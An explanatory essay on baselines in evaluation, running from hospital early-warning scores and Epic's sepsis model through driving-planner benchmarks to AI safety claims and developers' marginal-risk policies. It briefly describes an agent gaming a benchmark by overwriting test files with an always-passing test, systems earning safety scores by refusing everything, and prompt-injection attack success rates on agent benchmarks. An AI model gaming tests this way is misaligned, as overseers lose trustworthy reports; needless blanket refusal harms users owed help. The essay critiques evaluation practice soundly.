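*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of the stays (4.6%), the patient died on an ordinary ward or went straight from there to intensive care.

Three of the scores are simple sums of points: NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the older MEWS. The other three are proprietary AI scores: the Epic Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index, and eCART. The Epic Deterioration Index is the most widely available because it comes with the record-keeping software that Epic sells to hospitals. Epic has not published how the index works. eCART combines many decision trees and uses dozens of inputs.

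The AUROC column shows how well each score predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The other columns give results at each score's moderate-risk threshold, and the last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | False alarms per patient caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 4.3 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 6.8 |
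| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 7.2 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 5.5 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 7.9 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 8.5 |

Epic's index flagged more patients than NEWS did but identified fewer of those who deteriorated. Its AUROC was also lower at all seven campuses, though the overall gap was only 0.02.

At the high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and 11 for eCART. Edelson and colleagues counted every missed patient as zero hours of warning, and Epic's index missed 46% of deteriorating patients. This pulls its median close to zero however early its other alerts came, so the one-hour figure makes the index look worse than it is. Epic's index also flagged fewer patients than NEWS, 10.5% against 14.2%.

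eCART clearly beat the simple scores. At the moderate-risk threshold it caught almost as many patients as NEWS, with 41% fewer false alarms. Edelson and colleagues attribute this partly to inputs that track changes over time, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, which NEWS lacks. But Edelson has a stake in the company that sells eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek hold patents on it, so a comparison by researchers with no such interest would be valuable.

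The study may also have slightly underestimated Epic's index. Staff could see the scores from Epic's index and the Rothman Index, while the researchers calculated the other four afterward. If a nurse acted on a high Epic score and prevented a decline, the study would have counted a useful warning as a false alarm. The results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large bias less likely.

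By contrast, studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University found that Epic's index outperformed NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, and staff who saw a high Epic score may have been more likely to make those calls. The studies together suggest that the two scores are about equally good, and that which one does better depends on the hospital and the definition of deterioration. A hospital therefore has little reason to assume that Epic's index is more accurate than NEWS, which is a sum that anyone can check.

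### Deaths after hospitals adopted Epic's index

A warning score with an ordinary AUROC may still save lives if staff respond to it well. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, introduced Epic's index at 11 hospitals and set it to alert rapid response teams automatically. In a study of 23,132 patients, the death rate among high-risk patients then fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. The share of these patients' stays that included a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

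The raw death rates imply a 24% drop in the odds of dying, but the drop was 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so part of the raw improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods. Other changes could also have contributed. The hospitals trained staff, and the response teams got involved more often. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, told Rutgers Health that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" and not from the algorithm itself. A before-and-after study can't show whether the same teams would have saved as many patients if NEWS had triggered the alerts. Testing that would require some hospitals to use NEWS while others used the algorithm.

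### Epic's sepsis model

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552), according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

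Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, so Epic's model, which caught 33%, was better than guessing. Part of the gap between that result and Epic's own figure came from how sepsis cases were labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

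The timing of the predictions was a more serious problem. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before a patient's tests and treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy had therefore come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

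Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only predictions made before staff appeared to suspect sepsis, so it no longer depends heavily on doctors' suspicions.

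Some of the improvement could come from how the study identified sepsis, which required orders for antibiotics and a culture. Staff were seeing alerts from the new version, which could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught to 42% to 54%, depending on the site.

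Wong and colleagues write that the new version outperforms simple bedside scores for sepsis, but the figures for those scores come from studies of different patients. A comparison on the same patients, like the one at Yale, would show how much the new version improves on those scores. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

### Predicting a car's path without looking at the road

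Researchers often test driving software on recorded trips. The software receives the recording up to a certain moment and plans a path for the next few seconds. The main score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. This is called open-loop testing because the software's plan never affects what happens next. One popular set of recordings, nuScenes, has about 1,000 scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore.

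Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network that had no information about the road or other traffic. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based system in the comparison. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test cases.

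Researchers set the command by checking where the human driver went over the next three seconds, so it contained part of the answer. The camera-based systems also received this command, as was standard practice. The car's recent path was a more questionable input, because the human driver had produced it and the camera-based systems generally did not use it.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison without the recent path. They also tested an even simpler rule, which continues straight ahead at the current speed, and measured how often the planned path hits the edge of the road.

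| Method | Average path error | Collisions | Hits road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

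Without information about the car's own motion, UniAD and VAD, both camera-based systems, had larger path errors than driving straight ahead. This is largely because the car is going straight in 73.9% of the recordings, but also because the score gives only a small penalty to a path that leaves the road by a small distance. All the camera-based versions hit the road edge much less often than driving straight ahead did.

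When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect any objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. VAD had learned to rely mostly on the car's own speed, which would be dangerous on a real road, yet the usual score barely reflected the problem.

A system can also score well on the road-edge measure by staying still. When the researchers set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and hit the road edge in 1.23% of cases, half its normal rate.

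### A rule that keeps its lane and its distance

In closed-loop testing, the software controls a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own decisions. The nuPlan simulator does this with 15-second scenarios built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to compare learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule from 2000. The rule follows the center of the lane and sets the car's acceleration by this formula:

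acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)ᵏ − (g₀ / g)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, g the gap to the car in front and g₀ the safe gap. The exponent k is set by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², k is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the safe gap is 20 meters. At 12 m/s with a 40-meter gap, the result is 1 − 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.34, so the car speeds up gently. If the gap shrinks to 20 meters, the result is 1 − 0.41 − 1 = −0.41, and the car slows down.

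Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed, which has no learned parts:

1. It generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
2. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps moving at the same speed and in the same direction.
3. It scores the paths for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
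4. If even the best path would lead to a crash within two seconds, it brakes hard.

The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios. The driving score is from the version in which other cars react.

| Planner | Type | Driving score | Path-prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule | 77 | 38 |
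| PDM-Closed | Rule | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule plus small network | 92 | 84 |

The learned planners were generally better at predicting the human's path but worse at driving. In closed-loop tests, small errors add up until the car is in situations that were rare in the planner's training data. The rule keeps the car on the road, though it might choose a different lane from the human driver and so score very badly on prediction.

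An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It averaged 90 over two driving scores and the prediction score, compared with 87 for the runner-up. The network in PDM-Hybrid adjusts only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator never uses to steer the car, so the network could affect only the prediction score. Based on the scores from the 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed alone would have averaged about 76, too low to win.

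PDM-Closed had an advantage in the driving tests because it picks its path with a formula very similar to the one the simulator uses for grading. The original Intelligent Driver Model did not have this advantage and still beat the best learned planner, by five points in tests with reactive traffic and three in tests with non-reactive traffic. Both rules relied on perfect maps and perfect knowledge of nearby objects, and PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so the results are weak evidence of how either would perform on a real road.

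The other leading entries in the challenge combined learning with hand-written rules, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) concludes that learned planners needed such rules to drive well. Jie Cheng and colleagues have since reported, also in 2024, that PLUTO, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, narrowly beat PDM-Closed in nuPlan scenarios where other cars repeat their recorded movements. That result also depended on a rule-based step that simulates PLUTO's proposed paths and helps choose among them. Without it, PLUTO scored below PDM-Closed.

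## When the baseline is what misleads

A comparison can also be unfair because of the baseline. PDM-Closed, for example, had an advantage because it chose its paths with nearly the same formula that the simulator used for grading. Other flaws can make a baseline look too strong or too weak, and each needs a different check.

### Giving up usefulness to win on safety

Refusing every request, copying the source and doing nothing all get perfect scores on a safety measure by giving up usefulness. The remedy is to plot each system's safety against its usefulness. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one, so a program that refuses everything can't dominate an assistant that does any useful work.

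The chart should also include rules that refuse at random. Suppose that 20% of the requests to a chatbot are harmful. A program that answers everything gives a harmless response 80% of the time and serves every legitimate user. A program that refuses a random 60% of requests is harmless 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 92% of the time and serves 40% of legitimate users. Suppose a trained model also serves 40% of legitimate users but is harmless only 90% of the time. Neither answering everything nor refusing everything does at least as well as this model on both measures, but random refusal serves as many legitimate users and is harmless more often.

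A program that refuses at random can reach any point on the straight line between refusing every request and refusing none by changing how often it refuses. A trained model has to be above that line to show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Information nobody will have in time

A baseline is a real alternative only if its inputs exist when the system has to answer. The text-similarity control in *PARALLAX* fails this condition because it needs the reference answer. Evaluators can check for this problem by listing when each input becomes available, then rerunning the baseline without the ones that arrive too late.

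Tuning can bring in the same kind of information. Most methods have settings that a researcher chooses by trying several values, and choosing the values that do best on the test uses answers that nobody will have later. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measured the effect for eight network designs on five datasets. Tuning on the test raised the scores by nearly the same amount. On three of the datasets, the designs ranked exactly as they did when the settings came from separate data, though one of these, CIFAR-10, is weak evidence because the designs' scores differed too much for tuning to reorder them. A ranking can apparently stay the same when both the baseline and the trained system are tuned on the test, but tuning only the baseline this way raises only the baseline's score.

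### Unequal tuning, data and prompts

Comparing a carefully tuned system with a neglected baseline can greatly exaggerate a gain. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) evaluates a method that applies models built for tables to sound and other data. An earlier version of the analysis used an untuned linear classifier as the baseline and found gains of about 41 percentage points on three datasets. On one of them, US8K, the linear classifier scored 0.55 and the new method about 0.97. Tuned XGBoost scored about 0.90, which cut the gain from 42 points to seven. XGBoost is also a stronger kind of model than a linear classifier, so tuning doesn't explain all of that change.

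Speedups depend on the baseline in the same way. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that speed up software, the best version of one program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search actually improved.

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common weak baselines are in graph learning. Graph-learning methods make predictions about items in a network using the links between them. The usual simple baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that ignores the links. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers, then compared each score with the best one already published by another paper for the same method and dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly worse than the best published one.

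That percentage probably overstates the problem. The papers have about 31 results each, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. If each result had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 54% of papers would have at least one. The best of many published scores is also partly due to luck, and some of the matched results may come from incompatible tests. The share of individual results that fell short is more informative. It reached 29.6% on the worst dataset, far above the 2.5% expected from false alarms alone.

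Many of the shortfalls were large. Suppose a paper reports a score of 70% for a baseline, another paper had already got 76% with the same baseline, and the best known method of any kind scores 80%. Using the 76% figure closes 60% of the gap between the reported baseline and the best method. In Ritzert's data, using the better baseline figure closed at least half of this gap in 38.5% of cases.

Better baselines can also change which method comes first. On the Cornell dataset, the best MLP score in the literature beat every link-using method in 57.3% of the papers that reported results on it. Some of those papers came out before that score, so their authors couldn't have known about it. Ritzert concludes that researchers should take MLPs seriously as baselines and avoid datasets on which the links don't matter.

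A fair comparison gives both sides the same task, labeled examples, number of tuning attempts and effort on prompts. The rebuttal to *AXBENCH* gave its two sides different concepts, so their tasks differed. The final scores should come from items that neither side used for tuning. If a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts on 300 items and reports the best result, luck could add about four points at an accuracy near 80%, an effect that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the winner's curse. The gain would be smaller if the prompts tended to fail on the same items.

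### Chance and the non-inferiority margin

Even a fair comparison can be too small to settle anything. If a system answers a share p of n items correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

KalshiBench had 300 items. If a system gets 240 of them right, p is 0.8 and the margin is 4.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75.5% to 84.5%.

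Suppose that a simple baseline gets 246 of the same 300 items right, or 82%. Because both took the same test, only the items on which they disagree matter. Say the baseline alone is right on 21 items and the system alone on 15. The difference is (15 − 21) / 300 = −2 points, and its standard error is

√(21 + 15 − (21 − 15)² / 300) / 300 = 0.020

The 95% interval therefore runs from −5.9 to +1.9 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a system that is almost six points worse than the baseline. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a non-significant result can mean that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too small to tell them apart. If developers could use such a result to claim that their system is as good as the baseline, they would have a reason to run small tests.

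A claim of "as good as" needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice. Drug regulators require one in trials that aim to show a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the margin before seeing the data, on practical grounds such as the number of extra errors that users could tolerate.
2. Run both methods on the same items and calculate the 95% interval for the difference, system minus baseline.
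3. Call the system non-inferior only if the whole interval is above minus the margin.

With a margin of two points, the system in the example fails, because the lower end of its interval, −5.9, is below −2. Even an exact tie would fail on this test, because if the two methods disagreed on 36 items and split them evenly, the interval would be −3.9 to +3.9. At the same rate of disagreement, a tie would pass only on a test of more than about 1,150 items. The test would need about 2,350 items to give two truly equal methods an 80% chance of passing.

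The procedure can also justify choosing a simple rule. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a method has an "efficiency gain" if it is non-inferior to another and uses less of some resource, such as computing time or human review. A hospital that prefers NEWS to an AI product could defend its choice on these grounds without showing that NEWS is more accurate.

Safety researchers have started to use a two-sided version, which tests whether two results are equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models score differently on safety tests when they run inside a scaffold, software that organizes their reasoning or splits work among several copies. The margin was two points, the smallest difference the researchers thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Four of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. The overall effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was statistically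 significant but within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter by that standard.

The right margin depends on how high the scores are. A two-point drop from 70% raises the failure rate from 30% to 32%, but the same drop from 98% doubles it, from 2% to 4%. Evaluators can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the 300-item example, that margin is 5.9 points, and readers can decide whether they could accept such a loss.

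### A reference that moves

Non-inferiority tests can allow a large total decline when a developer repeats them. If each new version is allowed to be two points worse than the one before it, five versions can lose ten points without failing a test. Marginal risk, the extra risk from a new AI model relative to some baseline, can build up in the same way.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that each model may look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

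Suppose that five releases in a row each add 10% to the risk that existed just before them:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

If five successive releases each raise risk by 10%, the total is 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the original risk. A policy that allows up to 15% more risk than the latest models would approve all five releases, while one that allows up to 25% more than the original level would stop the third.

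A good argument for the post-AI baseline is that withholding a new model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. But the earlier model may be available only because its developer made the same argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the argument most strongly for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

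Marginal risk can also look small for every developer at once. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure from the discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. With only two of the developers, it would be 96%, so each developer can correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

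The two largest developers' policies combine a fixed baseline with a moving one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. A footnote defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is fixed, but competitors' models can still affect what Anthropic does. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what others did, but the current one does not. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by citing other companies' models, it has to explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

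OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. Its first biological and chemical threshold compares the help a model gives a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI research, the reference is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. In September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

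Microsoft's February 2025 policy considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger tool. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They doubt that a company can reliably measure a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from the outside. They also note that some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company relaxes its safeguards, the second company exposes its own users, so total harm rises even though the first chatbot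 was already available. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A reference point can also change when a company rewrites its policy. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that xAI once required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. A later version of the policy refers more generally to acceptance criteria with a safety margin.

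The remedy is to report risk relative to both a fixed date and current alternatives, and to set a limit on the increase since the fixed date. The comparison with the fixed date shows how far the total risk has risen, and the comparison with current alternatives helps a company decide whether withholding a model would do any good. A fixed date has drawbacks, because test participants who have never relied on AI will become harder to find, and some risks have no earlier level to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates of similar events to estimate the risk without language models, but notes that this doesn't work in the same way for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

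### Weak human baselines

A safety standard based on human performance depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

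A later audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), checked 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Human baselines were available for 49, but only one of those stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers usually can't tell how long people had to study an image, or whether they could see the details the question was about.

Small groups are another weakness of human baselines. If ten people average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 59% to 81%. A model that scores 78% is above the group's average, but this doesn't show that it is better than people in general.

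How researchers combine people's answers also matters. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A model with 85% accuracy is better than the average reviewer but worse than the majority vote. If a hospital already has three doctors review each difficult case, the majority vote is the right baseline.

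A weak human baseline can make an AI system look safer or more dangerous than it is. A medical AI looks safer when it is compared with tired or poorly briefed doctors, and a model looks more dangerous when it is compared with unmotivated experts on a test of weapons knowledge.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, addresses much of this. It asks developers to state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources participants could use. Developers also have to report any differences between the human test and the AI test. Those without a human baseline have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

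### Averages that hide rare disasters

Most safety scores are averages, and a high average can hide a few severe failures. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, built a tool that grades a model's behavior in each test scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The overall score is the average grade, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The tool therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0.

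Suppose a test grades 100 scenarios from 0 to 4 and reports the total as a percentage of the maximum, and a simple baseline scores 80. Model A gets a 3 in every scenario, so it scores 75. Model B gets a 4 in 90 scenarios and a 0 in the other ten, so it scores 90. Only model B beats the baseline, but it fails disastrously in those ten scenarios, while model A never does. Gautam and colleagues compared two real models for use in Norwegian public services and found that which one was safer depended on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk.

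Severe failures are also easy to miss when another model does the grading. Gautam and colleagues compared several graders with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave "low" or "pass" grades to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had put in the two most serious categories. Two larger graders did so for about 10% of those cases.

A failure that never appears in the test can't affect any score. If a system has no severe failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures a day for a chatbot that handles a million similar requests daily. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. In the 300-trial test, the chatbot would tie with a program that refuses everything, since neither would have a severe failure.

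Researchers can find rare failures more often by testing scenarios where failures are likely, such as determined attacks. The failure rate in those scenarios doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, so a developer also needs data on how often the scenarios arise.

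## The case for requiring baselines in safety claims

The argument for putting a baseline behind every safety claim has four premises:

1. A safety claim is a comparison. To call a system safe is to say that it does no more harm than some alternative, such as an older system, a careful person or no system at all.
2. A score can't support that comparison until readers know what the alternative would score on the same test.
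3. Trivial baselines cost almost nothing to run.
4. If a system loses to a trivial baseline, either the claim is unsupported or something is wrong with the score or the test.

If all four premises hold, anyone who bases a safety claim on a score should report baseline scores next to it. Premise 2 has the most evidence. On R-Judge, for example, labeling every log "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.69, so a score of 0.70 is only 0.01 above that baseline.

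### Objections and replies

Some safety claims look absolute, and these are a fair exception to premise 1. For example, a regulator might require fewer than one fatal failure per million hours of use, and a system could meet that limit without outperforming any baseline. But such a limit applies to harm in the world, and developers mostly report test scores. A score of 95% on a test of refusals isn't a rate of harm, so it still needs a reference.

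Premise 3 holds for constant rules but not for every baseline. Some baselines need no experiment, because anyone who knows the share of positive cases can calculate the Brier score of the base-rate forecast and the F1 of flagging every case. Testing resistance to attack takes much more work. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that these tests need far more computation than earlier robustness research, and that bias and noise enter at several stages. Even in these tests, a constant rule needs only grading, because no attack can change its answer. Human baselines and well-tuned simple models cost real money. The argument therefore supports requiring trivial baselines everywhere, and more expensive ones only where the stakes justify them.

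Developers can also weaken premise 2 by choosing flattering baselines, because a baseline is informative only if it is fair. An untuned classifier or a group of tired doctors makes almost any system look good. Constant rules are hard to rig this way because they have no settings to leave untuned. For other baselines, the best protection is to publish the test outputs so that a skeptic can add a stronger baseline later. Several of the corrections in earlier sections were possible only because researchers had published detailed results.

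A simple rule may also beat a system without doing the intended task, as when it copies a text instead of summarizing it. Premise 4 already allows for this objection, because the system's loss may show only that the score doesn't measure the task. The developer then needs a second measure before claiming anything, but the loss alone doesn't show that the system is bad.

New methods raise a harder problem for premise 4. Learned driving planners lost to a hand-written rule in 2023, and many AI weather models still lose to climatology. If reviewers had treated each loss as a reason to stop, they would have cut off work that was improving. Researchers whose method loses to a plain prompt can't claim that it makes models safer today, but they can still argue that it is worth another two years of work. Reviewers and funders won't always keep these claims apart, so a strict rule would probably end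 some good early work. Requiring researchers to report the comparison, but not to win it, keeps most of the benefit and loses less of that work.

The remaining worry is that readers may treat beating a baseline as a certificate of safety. This doesn't undermine the four premises, which cover only what follows from losing to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues give a good example from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. An agent that does nothing should fail its tests, so an idle baseline would not reveal a problem. Yet an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

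One trivial baseline can reveal a flaw in a benchmark that another misses. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that dumps the whole database into its reply. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing. A benchmark's floor should be the best score among several trivial baselines, and even beating that floor rules out only one simple explanation for the score.

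### Checklists and reporting standards

The most direct request for baselines is in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. Two of its 13 reporting items cover baseline results, one from a non-AI baseline, such as a human expert, and the other from a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, six had a non-AI baseline and only one, GAIA, got credit for a trivial agent. That credit was generous, because GAIA's developers had reported the results of a search engine, which uses the question and is therefore a simple baseline. If a trivial baseline must ignore the question, none of the ten had reported one. The benchmarks mostly tested ability rather than safety, and their developers may have added baselines since.

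Zhu and colleagues wrote an example of good reporting for BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. An agent that does nothing scores 0%, and a human expert scores about 93%. These two numbers let readers see where any score in between falls.

In their survey of agent-safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues propose eight things that every new one should report:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has
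- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any language model used as a judge
- the correlation with general capability benchmarks

The proposal's list doesn't include a trivial agent's score. The proposal still addresses the main danger, because the joint measure and the refusal rate would expose an agent that earns its safety score by doing nothing. But it doesn't address mistakes in the scoring software, and the survey's own experiment may contain such a mistake.

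That experiment ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which models were safest. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10. On AgentDojo, the test of hidden instructions, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 1.00, the worst possible. On InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness, attacks on those three models succeeded in none of 50 cases. Grok 4.20 was the safest model on AgentDojo, with a rate of 0.40, but the least safe on two of the other benchmarks.

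Li and colleagues interpret this as real vulnerability in capable agents that follow every instruction. But the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. The experiment calculated attack success as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score, which would have reversed the ranking if that score already counted successful attacks. Recalculating W from the rounded scores of the 11 models with complete results gives about 0.19 as published and about 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed. Part of the agreement after reversal comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 on every benchmark.

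The published scores don't show which reading is right, but testing an idle agent could. An idle agent can't carry out an attacker's instructions, so its attack success rate has to be 0. If the software gave it 1.00, the scores would be reversed, and the survey's main finding would need revision.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, generally one that has already been through a full risk assessment. This works like a non-inferiority test, but because the reference is another trained model, passing doesn't show that either model meets a minimum standard of safety.

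### Capability as the reference

A safety score can also rise just because models become more capable. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability across many models. They argued that when a benchmark correlates closely with capability, developers can present capability gains as safety progress.

General capability can serve as a simple baseline for safety claims. Suppose the formula 20 + 0.7 × capability predicts truthfulness scores well across existing models. A company's old model scores 65 on both capability and truthfulness, and its new model scores 80 on capability and 77 on truthfulness. Truthfulness rose by 12 points, but the formula predicts a rise of 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 from capability alone. That leaves 1.5 points that could be due to the company's safety work. The 12 points are still a real gain for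 users, and the benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may really be more truthful. But because the score correlates so closely with capability, it can't alone show what safety research added.

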